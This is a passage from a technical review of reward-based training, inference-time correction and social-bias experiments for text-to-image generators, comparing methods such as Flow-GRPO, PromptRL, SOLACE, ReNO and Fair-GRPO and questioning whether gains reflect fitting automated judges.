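The overall GenEval scores are consistent with the six task scores in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which average 64% before training and 95% after. Wang and colleagues obtained 92% in their own tests at a higher resolution, so there is little doubt that the score rose.

Its meaning is less clear because GenEval's checking program supplied both the reward and the final score. Liu's team removed the test prompts from the training set, including versions that differed only in the order of the objects. This rules out memorising the test prompts, but the model may still have learned to draw the kind of picture that the object detector recognises.

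GenEval's known mistakes suggest that some of this happened. Kamath's team found that GenEval's detector rejects many correct pictures from newer generators. A score of 95% is therefore hard to reach unless the pictures also suit the detector. Older generators such as Stable Diffusion 2.1 lost fewer points to these mistakes.

Wang's team tested whether the improvement depended on the wording of the prompts. They had a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, rewrite the prompts without changing their meaning. The table gives the results.

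| Generator | GenEval, original wording | GenEval, rewritten | Lettering, original wording | Lettering, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 58% | 63% | 48% | 53% |
| Flow-GRPO | 92% | 81% | 89% | 86% |

Rewriting the prompts helped the untrained generator but harmed the trained one. Flow-GRPO's lead on GenEval shrank from 34 points to 18, so nearly half of it depended on GenEval's stock phrases. Wang and colleagues conclude that the generator memorised superficial features of language and did not learn the underlying concepts, but this is too strong, since just over half of the lead remained. For lettering, the lead shrank less, from 41 points to 33.

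Lettering also improved on two other sets of test prompts, where Flow-GRPO scored 83% and 73%, compared with 44% and 33% for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, a close relative of its base model. These gains are probably real, because a generator can't easily get a high score from a text reader without drawing readable letters, although the rest of the picture may suffer.

Zhu's team also reports scores from reward models it did not use in the GenEval training, measured on DrawBench, a separate set of varied prompts. With the KL penalty, the average ImageReward score rose from 0.87 to 1.03, while an aesthetic score fell from 5.39 to 5.25. Without the penalty, GenEval accuracy was the same 95%, but the ImageReward score fell to 0.44 and the aesthetic score to 4.93.

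These results indicate that Flow-GRPO removed many real prompt errors, but fewer than the rise from 63% to 95% suggests. All of the measurements are automatic, so having people count the errors in pictures generated from rewritten prompts before and after training would give a better estimate of the improvement.

Zhu and colleagues developed a faster alternative to Flow-GRPO by extending the algebra behind Diffusion-DPO from pairs to groups. They take each picture's outside reward and its log-ratio to a reference model, and subtract the group's weighted average from each. This cancels the unknown term log Z(c), as it does for a pair, and training makes the two sets of differences match. The method raised the same base model's GenEval accuracy from 63% to 93%, with an aesthetic score of 5.44.

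### Training the prompt rewriter and the generator together

Many products rewrite prompts before generation, so a generator that fails on new wording is a practical problem. Wang's team addressed it by training both parts at once. Their system, PromptRL, uses the generator FLUX.1-dev and a small version of Qwen2.5-VL as the rewriter:

1. For each prompt, the rewriter writes six new versions, and the program keeps two copies of the original.
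2. The generator draws a picture for each of the eight, with different starting noise.
3. The reward program scores the pictures, and the program calculates their advantages within the group of eight.
4. The generator trains on all eight pictures. The rewriter trains only on its own six versions, and wordings that led to above-average pictures become more likely.

The rewriter's gradient is the sum of A_i · ∇ log π(p_i | p_0), where p_0 is the original prompt, p_i is a new version, and π is the rewriter's probability of writing that version. The generator's gradient has the same form, with the probability of the picture in place of π. No gradient passes between the two networks.

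Rewriting the prompt also makes the pictures more varied, which GRPO needs. Strong generators tend to draw similar pictures each time they are given the same prompt. The CLIP similarity between FLUX.1-dev's pictures for one prompt was 0.92 to 0.93, compared with 0.58 to 0.72 for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Rewriting reduced FLUX.1-dev's similarity to about 0.85.

PromptRL scored 97% on GenEval with its rewriter and 94% without it, while the original FLUX.1-dev scored 66%. RePrompt, an earlier method that trained only a rewriter, raised the same generator from 66% to 76%. Most of PromptRL's gain therefore seems to require changes to the generator.

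When the group included two copies of the original prompt, the generator scored 94% without the rewriter, compared with 77% with one copy and 83% with none. Wang's team explains that a single original usually scored lower than the rewritten versions, so its advantage was almost always negative and the generator learned little about how to draw from it.

PromptRL's reward also came from GenEval's own program, so the same doubts about fit to the detector apply. The higher score with the rewriter is weaker evidence than the test with Qwen's neutral rewriting, because PromptRL's rewriter had learned which wordings suit its image generator.

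### What a generator can learn without outside feedback

To find out how much of an improvement comes from feedback, researchers need a comparison in which the generator trains in a similar way but receives no outside judgement. Kim and Cho, in *Improving Text-to-Image Generation with Intrinsic Self-Confidence Rewards*, provide something close to this. Their method, SOLACE, rewards a generator for pictures that it finds easy to restore:

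1. The generator draws a group of 16 pictures for a prompt.
2. The program adds eight known samples of noise to each finished picture, at several noise levels.
3. The generator estimates the added noise, and the program calculates the mean squared error at each level.
4. The reward is the average of −log(error) over the noise levels, so halving every error raises it by 0.69.
5. Training uses the Flow-GRPO objective with this reward.

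The idea is that a generator has learned what real pictures look like, so it should restore a picture more accurately when the picture is plausible and fits the prompt. Kim and Cho found that this confidence rose when they improved the pictures by using more denoising steps or switching on guidance. They then compared SOLACE with Flow-GRPO on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The Flow-GRPO rows show three separate training runs, each with a different reward.

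| Training | GenEval | Lettering | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 61% | 22.34 |
| Flow-GRPO, GenEval reward | 95% | 65% | 22.51 |
| Flow-GRPO, lettering reward | 67% | 92% | 22.41 |
| Flow-GRPO, PickScore reward | 54% | 68% | 23.50 |
| SOLACE | 71% | 67% | 22.41 |
| Flow-GRPO with PickScore, then SOLACE | 77% | 70% | 22.73 |

SOLACE gained six points on GenEval and six on lettering, about a fifth of what Flow-GRPO gained when trained with a reward for each measure. Outside feedback seems to account for most of the difference, but the comparison overstates its benefit because Flow-GRPO trained on the measures in the table and SOLACE did not. For the same reason, SOLACE's gain on GenEval can't come from fitting the benchmark's detector. In a study with 40 people and about 3,600 responses, participants also preferred SOLACE's pictures to the original generator's for both realism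 and fit to the prompt.

Training on outside feedback from PickScore lowered GenEval accuracy from 65% to 54%. In one example, the generator drew a yellow motorcycle when the prompt asked for a yellow bicycle and a red motorcycle. Further training with SOLACE raised accuracy to 77%, but the generator lost about two thirds of its gain in PickScore. Kim and Cho describe this loss as mild.

SOLACE can push a generator toward blank images, because noise is easiest to estimate on a blank surface. When Kim and Cho applied its reward to too many denoising steps, or generated the training pictures without guidance, the generator collapsed into producing textureless images.

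### Which errors fell most

The table shows the share of pictures that failed each GenEval task. PromptRL's figures are for the generator without its rewriter.

| Task | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | After Flow-GRPO | FLUX.1-dev | After PromptRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 76% | 1% | 78% | 7% |
| Count | 50% | 5% | 26% | 5% |
| Two objects in different colours | 48% | 14% | 55% | 15% |
| Two objects | 22% | 1% | 19% | 4% |
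| Colour of one object | 19% | 8% | 21% | 5% |

Position errors fell most, and errors in matching colours to objects remained the most common. The training prompts partly explain this pattern. Liu's team used seven position prompts for every five on counting, three on matching colours and one on the colour of a single object, because the base model was weakest at position. PromptRL trained on the same set. The kind of feedback also matters, since Diffusion-DPO, which learned from general preferences, barely changed position errors on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and increased them on Stable Diffusion XL.

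Lettering improved about as much as GenEval accuracy, but only when developers rewarded lettering itself. Flow-GRPO's reward for correct objects raised the lettering score by four points, and its reward for lettering raised GenEval accuracy by two. One generator can still learn both. Wang's team trained PromptRL on a mix of prompts for GenEval, lettering and PickScore, with one reward for each prompt. It scored 93% on GenEval and 96% on lettering, close to its results with separate training.

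None of these experiments counted malformed drawing directly. GenEval's program doesn't check hands, so there is no reason to expect Flow-GRPO to correct them. Lee's raters saw slightly worse image quality after training, while Kim and Cho's participants found SOLACE's pictures more realistic, but image quality and realism both cover much more than structural faults. The best evidence is still the experiment by Liang's team, in which people found Muse's pictures more plausible after it was retrained on pictures with high predicted plausibility.

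There is even less evidence on factual errors, because none of the rewards checks a picture against the facts. SOLACE can't supply the missing knowledge, since a generator that has learned a false association may easily restore the false picture. Training to reduce factual errors would require a judge that can check the relevant facts, and current judges are least reliable on prompts that depend on such facts.

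## Experiments that correct images while they are being generated

Feedback can also improve a picture without changing the generator's parameters, but each request then takes more computation. A program can draw several pictures and keep the best, adjust the starting noise, or have a vision-language model criticise a picture and then revise it.

### Drawing several pictures and keeping one

Best-of-N selection draws N pictures from different starting noise and keeps the one the judge scores highest. If each picture has an independent chance p of being correct, the chance that at least one is correct is

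1 − (1 − p)^N

At p = 0.3, the chance that at least one of five pictures is correct is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. The user gets a correct picture that often only if the judge always recognises a correct picture when there is one. Suppose a judge passes 90% of correct pictures and 20% of wrong ones, and the program picks at random among those that pass. Then 66% of the pictures that pass are correct, since 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.14) = 0.66. With five pictures, the user gets a correct one about 62% of the time, and drawing more can't raise this above 66%.

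Prompts also differ in difficulty. *Reflect-DiT* (Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues, 2025) tested best-of-N on SANA-1.0, a generator with 1.6 billion parameters. Its GenEval accuracy was 62% with one picture, 70.5% with the best of four and 75.1% with the best of 20. If each picture had a 62% chance of being correct, whatever the prompt, and the judge always chose a correct picture when there was one, the best of four would have reached 98%. Some prompts must have had a much lower chance, the judge must have missed correct pictures, or both.

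Judging images also takes time, but *Tiny Inference-Time Scaling with Latent Verifiers* (2026) points out that most studies count only the denoising steps. The paper describes a judge that uses the generator's internal features instead of the finished picture. With a one-step generator, this cut the combined time for generating and judging images by 63.3%.

### Searching for better noise

Best-of-N draws its starting noise at random. Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2024), in *ReNO*, search for good noise by following the gradient of a reward. If ε_k is the noise at round k, the update is

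ε_{k+1} = ε_k + η · ∇_ε [ K(ε_k) + Σ_i λ_i · r_i(G(ε_k, c), c) ]

Here G is the frozen generator, c is the prompt, the r_i are reward models with weights λ_i, and η is the step size. The gradient passes back through the reward models and the generator, but only the noise changes. The remaining term is

K(ε) = (d − 1) · log‖ε‖ − ‖ε‖²/2

where d is how many numbers the noise contains. K is highest when the length ‖ε‖ equals √(d − 1), which is about the length of ordinary random noise. For 16,384 numbers, that is 128. This term discourages noise unlike any the generator met in training, which could produce strange pictures. It constrains only the length, however, so the noise can still acquire a pattern.

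ReNO uses generators that finish in one step, because a gradient can explode or vanish as it passes back through many steps. An earlier method that searched through a 50-step generator took 20 minutes per picture. ReNO takes 20 to 50 seconds for 50 rounds and keeps the highest-scoring picture. It combines scores from CLIP, ImageReward, HPSv2 and PickScore, so that one model's mistakes are less likely to give a picture the highest score.

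The method raised the GenEval accuracy of SD-Turbo, a one-step version of Stable Diffusion 2.1, from 49% to 62%. Accuracy on prompts with two objects rose from 51% to 82%, but accuracy on position rose only from 7% to 12%. Three other one-step generators reached similar overall scores with the method, between 59% and 65%. Eyring and colleagues suspect that the reward models limit these scores because they are poor at judging how objects fit together. Part of the gain may also come from ordinary selection, since the comparison is between the best of 50 pictures and a single one. Noise optimisation can also change which people a generator shows (see the section on social bias).

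### Revising the layout

A program can also repair a picture by following a written critique, then check the result. Wu, Lian and colleagues (2023), in *Self-correcting LLM-controlled Diffusion Models*, built an early loop of this kind around GPT-4 and an object detector. One of their prompts asks for a princess and four dwarfs, and DALL-E 3 drew five dwarfs. The loop proceeds as follows:

1. GPT-4 reads the prompt and lists the objects to look for, with their number and attributes: one princess and four dwarfs.
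2. The detector finds the objects in the picture and returns a numbered box for each, including five for dwarfs.
3. GPT-4 compares the boxes with the prompt and writes a corrected list with four dwarfs.
4. A program compares the two lists and derives the edits. Here, it has to delete one dwarf.
5. The program replaces that dwarf's area with fresh noise and runs the denoising again. It holds the rest of the picture fixed for the early steps, then lets everything change so that the edges blend.
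6. The detector checks the new picture. The loop ends when GPT-4 proposes no change or the program reaches its limit on rounds.

On 400 prompts about counts, attributes, positions and objects to leave out, one round of correction raised DALL-E 3's accuracy from 52.0% to 78.5%. But the loop used the same detector as the benchmark. With an older version of the detector in the loop, accuracy reached only 63.5%, a gain less than half as large. The older detector was weaker, which explains some of the difference, but the loop may also have been correcting pictures to suit the benchmark's detector. In a separate test on Stable Diffusion, the first round added 26 points and the second added only 5.5.

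### Generators trained to use critiques

An ordinary text-to-image generator can't take its own failed picture and a critique as input, so Li's team trained SANA-1.0 to do so. They generated pictures for 6,000 prompts and used an object detector to sort them and to fill in short critiques, such as a note that an object is missing. In each training example, the generator received up to three bad pictures with their critiques and learned to produce a good picture for the same prompt. When the system is in use, a fine-tuned vision-language model writes the critiques.

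In *From Reflection to Perfection*, Zhuo, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained FLUX.1-dev in a similar way on a million examples, each with a flawed picture, a better one and a written correction. Their system, ReflectionFlow, also rewrites the prompt between rounds. The table gives GenEval accuracy for both systems.

| System | One picture | Best of N | With critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflect-DiT on SANA-1.0, N = 20 | 62% | 75% | 81% |
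| ReflectionFlow on FLUX.1-dev, N = 32 | 67% | 85% | 91% |

Selection alone accounts for about two thirds of the first system's gain and three quarters of the second's. ReflectionFlow's prompt rewriting adds two points, and the critiques add the remaining four. Zhuo's team emphasises the hardest prompts, where accuracy rose from 10% to 81%. This is weaker evidence for critiques than it seems, because if every picture for these prompts had a 10% chance of being correct, perfect selection from 32 pictures would reach 97%.

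The team also compared ways to use 16 pictures. Revising one picture over 16 rounds gave 78% accuracy, compared with 74% for generating 16 pictures side by side. The choice of judge made a bigger difference. When GenEval's own checker chose among ReflectionFlow's pictures, accuracy reached 98%, so the usual judge's mistakes lowered accuracy by about seven points.

Both systems were trained partly on images that an object detector had sorted, so their GenEval scores may overstate the improvement. However, when people compared Reflect-DiT with best-of-20 on 100 more varied prompts, they preferred Reflect-DiT 53.3% of the time and best-of-20 32.3% of the time.

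### A loop without special training

Image editors that follow written instructions have since made such training less necessary. *Iterative Refinement Improves Compositional Image Generation* (Jaiswal, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2026) connects an existing generator and editor to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which serves as both critic and judge, without any training. After each picture, the critic writes an instruction and chooses one of four actions: edit the current picture, return to the previous one and edit that, start again, or stop. If an edit turns a cup blue but also tints the apples beside it, the critic can return to the previous picture and write an instruction to change only the cup.

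A loop has an advantage over selection when a prompt has many requirements. Suppose a prompt has seven, and a generator meets each one 60% of the time, independently. Only 2.8% of its pictures meet all seven, so even a perfect judge choosing from 16 pictures would find a correct one only 37% of the time. The average picture has 2.8 faults. If each edit has a 60% chance of repairing a fault and damages nothing else, repairing them all takes about five edits on average.

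The team gave both methods the same number of pictures and edits and used the same judge to select the final picture. The table shows the share of fully correct pictures on the most complex prompts of ConceptMix, a benchmark with seven levels of difficulty. The version with critiques runs two pictures through the loop in parallel.

| Generator | Pictures and edits per prompt | Selection only | With critiques |
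|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | 16 | 49.6% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 12 | 55.4% | 63.7% |
| GPT-Image-1 | 12 | 51.3% | 61.9% |

On the simplest prompts, Qwen-Image gained only 3.7 points, which fits the argument about many demands. On another benchmark, critiques helped most with positions in depth and hardly changed colours or textures, which were already good. People preferred the revised pictures in 58.7% of comparisons. These results are the strongest evidence so far that critiques add something to selection, because the generators are recent and selection had an equal number of attempts. However, the budget leaves out the time the critic takes, so the comparison was not exactly equal.

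### Rewriting prompts to avoid unsafe pictures

*Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation* (Jeon, Oh and colleagues, 2025) uses a loop to avoid unsafe images. A small vision-language model looks at the user's prompt and the latest picture, then either keeps the picture or writes a new prompt. A language model that sees only the prompt can miss harmless-looking wording that produces an unsafe picture, and it may needlessly rewrite a prompt that already works.

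The researchers trained this prompt rewriter and left the generator alone. It first learned from decisions by GPT-4.1, then from reinforcement learning with the reward

R = (1 − q) + β · s

where q is the score for inappropriate content from a classifier called Q16, and s is CLIP's similarity between the picture and the user's original prompt. Training rewards the increase in R from one picture to the next and gives a bonus of 0.3 for keeping a picture. Rewriting therefore pays only when the expected increase is more than 0.3.

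On 300 prompts from I2P, 49% of Stable Diffusion 1.4's pictures were inappropriate. An earlier rewriter that used only text reduced this to 24%. The new method reduced it to 18% after one round and 13% after three. The Q16 classifier was also part of the grading, so the gain may be partly a better fit to Q16.

More rounds also moved the pictures further from what users had asked for. An automated score for fit to the original prompt fell from 0.233 after one round to 0.212 after three, partly because the rewriter rarely stopped rewriting. Within three rounds, it had kept a picture for only 15% of prompts. A larger rewriter kept one for 89% of prompts. Its pictures scored 0.239 for fit, and 16% of them were inappropriate.

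### Missed errors and new ones

A critic can end a loop too early by missing a fault, or spoil a correct picture by reporting a fault that isn't there. Li's team shows correct pictures in which the critic missed a boat and a butterfly, probably because they were small or oddly shaped, and gave instructions to add them. Zhuo's team found that an open vision-language model reported nonexistent faults so often that they had to fine-tune it before using its critiques. In the 2023 study, GPT-4 Vision counted seven dwarfs in the picture that had five, which is one reason Wu and colleagues relied on a detector.

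Even an accurate critique can lead to a bad revision. When Wu's team asked their system to remove a person's hair, it removed the face as well. One of Reflect-DiT's pictures should have shown three seeds, but successive versions had two, five, one and then three. With Qwen-Image, the loop by Jaiswal and colleagues lowered accuracy on simple prompts about relations between objects from 88.3% to 80.5% when it revised one picture, but accuracy was 88.1% when it revised two. *SciGen-Verifier* (2026) reports that up to ten rounds raised the score for scientific images from 58.7 to 63.5, although some rounds lowered it. A program should therefore keep earlier versions, because the last one may not be the best.

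### The cost compared with training

Reflect-DiT took about a day to train. Generating 20 pictures with critiques then took 119 seconds, compared with 106 seconds for ordinary best-of-20, so most of the time goes to the extra pictures. A single picture would take about 5 seconds at the best-of-20 rate. Generating 20 with critiques would therefore add about 114 seconds per prompt, which on the same hardware would equal the day of training after about 760 prompts.

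Training can make those extra pictures unnecessary. PromptRL brought FLUX.1-dev to 94% on GenEval with one picture and no prompt rewriting, while ReflectionFlow needed 32 pictures to bring the same generator to 91%. Both scores may be inflated, ReflectionFlow's because it used a judge designed for the benchmark. Training is still likely to be cheaper for a service that generates millions of pictures. A loop makes more sense for occasional difficult prompts, or for a generator whose parameters the user can't change.

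Loops can also take longer than best-of-N because each revision has to wait for the previous one. With enough processors, best-of-N can generate 16 pictures in the time it takes to generate one. *UniRect-CoT* (2026) avoids repeated rounds by correcting the picture within a single denoising run. It uses a model that can both read and generate images. The model writes a critique of the unfinished picture, and a gradient derived from that critique steers the remaining steps.

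## Experiments on social bias, intended and unintended effects

Scoring pictures one at a time can't reward a balanced mix of people across a set, so feedback meant to reduce social bias has to assess many pictures together. Researchers have tried several ways of doing this. Others have studied how feedback meant only to improve quality affects the mix of people, which changed a great deal in some tests.

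### Feedback on groups of pictures

Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, trained a generator with a loss that measures the gap between the mix of people in its pictures and a target mix. Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, used a statistical parity reward that is highest when every group appears equally often.

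Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons*, used preferences between groups of pictures. For the prompt "a software engineer", there is no reason to prefer a picture of a woman to a picture of a man, but there is a reason to prefer a mixed group to a group of men. Their method, mDPO, replaces the two pictures in the Diffusion-DPO loss with two groups:

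L = −log S( B · (average g⁺ − average g⁻) )

As before, g is the amount by which training reduced the noise-estimation error on a picture. The averages are over the preferred group and the rejected group. A group's score is only the average of its pictures' scores, so the preference for balance comes entirely from the pictures the researchers put in the preferred group.

For each of 50 occupations, that group had six pictures, one of a man and one of a woman from each of three races. The rejected group came from the original Stable Diffusion 1.5. The team trained on 40 of the occupations and tested on the other ten. The table gives Simpson's diversity index, the probability that two pictures drawn at random show people from different categories. Its maximum is 0.5 for two genders and 0.67 for three races.

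| Training | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.110 | 0.124 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.318 | 0.454 |
| DPO, one picture against one | 0.283 | 0.447 |
| mDPO, six against six | 0.353 | 0.516 |

If every occupation had the same split, the gender scores would correspond to the rarer gender rising from about 6% to 23% of the pictures. Ordinary fine-tuning, which involves no comparison, produced about 85% of mDPO's gain on both measures. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from training the generator on balanced pictures, with a little more from comparing groups.

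### An index for several kinds of bias

In *HoloFair*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark and a training method around SpaFreq, a classifier that sorts pictures of single people into two genders, three age bands and five races. They trained it on about 120,000 pictures, including about 20,000 from eight generators. On 518 generated pictures with human labels, it classified gender correctly 98% of the time, age 95% and race 92%.

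The benchmark's score is the Multi-attribute, Group-wise Bias Index, or MGBI. It builds on normalised entropy, which is 1 for an even split and 0 if everyone falls into one category:

1. The generator makes pictures from neutral prompts such as "a photo of a person". The geometric mean of the entropies for gender, age and race is the intrinsic diversity, ID.
2. The generator makes pictures from prompts with one of nine adjectives, such as "poor", "successful" or "aggressive". The program calculates the same geometric mean for each adjective and takes the 10th percentile of the nine results, called CA.
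3. The index is MGBI = √(ID · CA).

For neutral prompts, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium had entropies of 0.987 for gender, 0.498 for age and 0.806 for race. Its CA was 0.37, so

ID = (0.987 · 0.498 · 0.806)^(1/3) ≈ 0.73

MGBI = √(0.73 · 0.37) ≈ 0.52

Using a geometric mean keeps good results elsewhere from offsetting one severe skew. But with only nine adjectives, the 10th percentile depends on the two worst results, so adding or dropping one adjective could change a generator's score considerably.

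Adjectives in the prompts reveal skews that don't appear with neutral prompts. Of eight generators, Stable Diffusion XL was the most diverse on neutral prompts, with an almost even split between men and women. For "poor", its gender entropy was 0.24, so 96% of the people had the same gender, though entropy doesn't show which. The model had the second-lowest CA of the eight. FLUX.1-dev had the highest MGBI, 0.68, and Blip3-o the lowest, 0.27.

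### Rewarding the scarcer group

The team's training method, Fair-GRPO, adapts Flow-GRPO. The generator draws N pictures for a prompt, SpaFreq classifies the people in them, and each picture receives a reward that depends on how many others fall into its category. If N_k is the number of pictures in category k, then

r = log( (N − N_k) / N_k )

If 14 of 16 pictures show men and two show women, each picture of a man receives a reward of log(2/14), or −1.95, and each picture of a woman receives log(14/2), or +1.95. The average reward is −1.46. It rises to zero at an even split, where every reward is zero.

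With more than two categories, an even spread no longer gives a reward of zero. If 20 pictures are spread evenly over five races, for example, each picture gets a reward of log(16/4), or 1.39. The program corrects this by subtracting the average reward of the categories. It then limits every reward to between −5 and 5 and adds the rewards for gender, age and race. The method keeps Flow-GRPO's KL penalty.

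Like other feedback training, Fair-GRPO can't reward pictures of a demographic group that the generator never draws. For the word "aggressive", Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium drew the rarer gender in only about 0.5% of its pictures. At that rate, fewer than one in ten of the team's sets of 20 pictures would include that gender.

| Generator | Training | ID | CA | MGBI | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
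| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | None | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 5.79 |
| | Fair-GRPO | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 5.76 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | None | 0.73 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 5.79 |
| | Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 5.34 |
| | Fair-GRPO | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 5.76 |

The paper reports an MGBI of 0.62 for ordinary fine-tuning, but its formula gives 0.60. Fine-tuning on the pictures collected for SpaFreq produced about half of Fair-GRPO's gain on the newer generator and lowered the aesthetic score much more. Rewarding gender balance alone raised MGBI to 0.63, compared with 0.58 for age alone and 0.59 for race alone.

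Some results on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium worsened, which the averages don't show. The share of the rarer gender rose from 0.5% to about 9% for "aggressive" but fell from 8% to 5.5% for "successful". Age diversity fell for five of the nine adjectives. The paper calls its 10,000 training prompts neutral in one place but says in another that they contain adjectives not used in the test, so it is unclear how far training on "a person" carries over to "a successful person".

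Fair-GRPO also balances gender, age and race separately. A group in which all the women are young and all the men are old could still receive the maximum reward for gender. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest rewarding combinations of attributes in future work.

### Did the generator learn to suit the classifier?

SpaFreq supplied both the reward during training and the labels for the final MGBI scores, so a generator could have raised its reward and its MGBI score together, partly by drawing people whom SpaFreq misclassifies. This weakens the paper's evidence against reward hacking, which is that MGBI, which it calls an external measure, rose along with the reward during training. The result does rule out simple memorisation, because the test prompts differ from the training prompts.

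SpaFreq is accurate on ordinary pictures, which makes a large error in the gender results less likely. But training shifts the generator towards pictures that earn a high reward, and the classifier may be less accurate on those. A second, unrelated classifier or human labels for a sample of the pictures would give a better estimate. The same problem affects Fair-GRPO's lead over rival methods, which was also measured with SpaFreq.

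The evidence on quality is also weaker than it looks. The aesthetic score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium fell by 0.03, which is still small but larger than the 0.0019 given in the paper's text. The team also reports an improvement in Fréchet Inception Distance, which is lower when a set of generated pictures is more like a set of real photographs, from 143 to 135. However, the photographs came from SpaFreq's training set, a collection of faces that the team had assembled to be demographically balanced. A generator that produces a more balanced mix of people would therefore score better even if no single picture became more realistic.

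### Scores that depend on race and gender

Most feedback training isn't meant to change who appears in a picture. To find out whether common judges are neutral in this respect, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, tested PickScore, ImageReward, HPS, VQAScore and CLIP on sets of matched pictures. The pictures in a set differ mainly in the race and gender of the person. (The matching is imperfect, since earrings, facial hair or the background may also differ.) The team put each judge's scores on a common scale and fitted the equation

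score = β₀ + β₁ · race + β₂ · gender + β₃ · (race × gender)

for each prompt. If the judge ignored race and gender, the last three coefficients would be near zero. Here β₂ is the average gap between pictures of women and pictures of men, in standard deviations.

The gaps were largest for occupations. On a set of plain portraits, an average of 27 of the 30 prompts with the widest gender gaps named an occupation. Judges tended to give higher scores to the gender that holds most of the jobs in an occupation in the United States. They also scored men higher for a substantial number of jobs held mostly by women, but did not score women higher for jobs held mostly by men. The gaps were smaller on pictures with uniforms and workplace backgrounds, possibly because these details gave the judges more information than a face alone.

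HPS and ImageReward ranked pictures of White people highest and pictures of Asian people lowest, even for unflattering prompts such as "dishonest". VQAScore ranked pictures of White people highest for positive descriptions but much lower for negative ones, which looks more like a stereotype than a general preference. This matters for prompt errors too, since developers use VQAScore to check whether a picture matches its prompt.

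### What optimising those scores does to pictures

A gap in scores matters more once a program starts to optimise those scores. Abdel Magid and colleagues used ReNO, which adjusts the starting noise to raise a score without changing the generator's parameters. They ran it for 100 rounds on three one-step generators, with one judge at a time.

The first test used prompts that specified the person's gender, sometimes with a race and an everyday activity, such as riding a bike or eating a pizza. A classifier checked the pictures for sexual content before and after optimisation. Optimising with PickScore raised the share of pictures with such content by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 points for men. The share of the visible body that was bare skin rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men. PickScore had the largest effect of all the judges on both measures.

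The effect probably comes from the sexual material in Pick-a-Pic, PickScore's training data. The experiment doesn't trace it to particular training examples, but it shows that a preference learned from one group of users can affect the images generated from a prompt about eating a pizza.

The second test was about race and gender when the prompt leaves them open. It needed starting noise that produced, for example, an Asian woman from a prompt for a doctor. Generators rarely do this by chance, so the researchers searched for suitable noise:

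1. FLUX.1-dev drew three reference pictures for each combination of four races, two genders and 15 occupations.
2. Over 200 rounds, a program adjusted random noise until a prompt that included the gender produced a picture similar to the references.
3. For another 200 rounds, it continued with a prompt that named only the occupation and its setting.
4. ReNO then optimised the judge's score from that noise, again with the neutral prompt.

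Of the pictures first classed as non-White, 76% were classed as White after optimisation with ImageReward, 89% with HPS and 36% with CLIP. Pictures first classed as White nearly always stayed White. More than 39% of the pictures first classed as female were classed as male after optimisation with ImageReward, and more than 26% with CLIP.

To test the direction of each judge's bias, the researchers also ran ReNO in reverse, to lower the score. Most pictures then kept their non-White classification, and with HPS and ImageReward more pictures were classified as Black. The result therefore depended on the direction of the optimisation, which is hard to explain by fragile noise alone. If the search had simply produced fragile noise, any further change would have returned the picture to the generator's usual output.

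The exact percentages are less certain. The program classified each picture by comparing the picture's CLIP encoding with the average encodings of photographs of people who had stated their own race and gender, and choosing the closest group. If optimisation changes the lighting or style, CLIP's classification could change even though viewers would see the same person. People would have to label the pictures to show how many of the changes are visible.

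The test is also harsher than most feedback training because it optimized a single score for 100 rounds on every picture, whereas developers often combine several scores and add a KL penalty. The 89% figure shows the direction in which optimizing for HPS changes pictures, but no generator was retrained, so it does not estimate how many people would become White in the output of a generator trained on HPS.

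### From preference data to trained generators

In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) retrained generators, though for video. Video generators commonly learn from reward models built for still images, so the team could trace bias from the preference data through the reward model to the finished videos.

The experiments began with pairs of pictures, one showing a man and the other a woman doing the same thing. In HPD v2, raters preferred the men for 18 of 26 activities. In Pick-a-Pic, users preferred the women for 11 of 18. The second result is weak evidence of any preference, because tossing a coin for each activity would give 11 or more heads about a quarter of the time.

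Next, the team used FLUX to generate pictures of people of both genders and seven ethnic groups doing 42 activities, with 100 pictures per prompt. They scored these pictures with reward models, using prompts that did not specify gender. Finally, they trained copies of one video generator on each reward model. Three vision-language models classified the people in the videos. Their labels correlated well with human judgements for gender (0.89) and less well for ethnicity (0.73).

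| Reward model used in training | Its score for men minus its score for women | Men in the videos | White people in the videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 90% | 89% |
| HPSv2.0 | +0.60 | 96% | 87% |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 61% | 93% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 69% | 88% |

The second column is in standard deviations. The share of men comes from prompts that named an ethnic group but no gender, and the last column comes from prompts about "a person".

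These shares are converted from the paper's measures. For ethnicity, the paper reports each group's share minus an equal share, which it gives as one seventh. That can't be right for every row, because one figure would then imply a negative share of Middle Eastern people. The figures add up if an equal share is one divided by the number of groups that appeared in the videos. The paper describes a large fall in the over-representation of White people after training with HPSv2.1, but on this reading their share rose slightly.

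Training had a large effect on gender and little on ethnicity. The gender changes matched the reward models' preferences in direction but not in size. PickScore and HPSv2.1 preferred women only slightly, and CLIP, from which both were developed, already had a preference of −0.07. Yet the share of men fell by 21 and 29 percentage points. Strong optimisation can turn a small difference in reward into a large difference in output, although training may also have changed the videos in other ways.

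A reward model's effect can also depend on the rest of the training. The same researchers compared two published video generators, VideoCrafter-2 and a version of it trained with HPSv2.1 and two video models. The share of men rose from 88% in the original to 92% in the trained version, whereas training with HPSv2.1 alone had lowered it.

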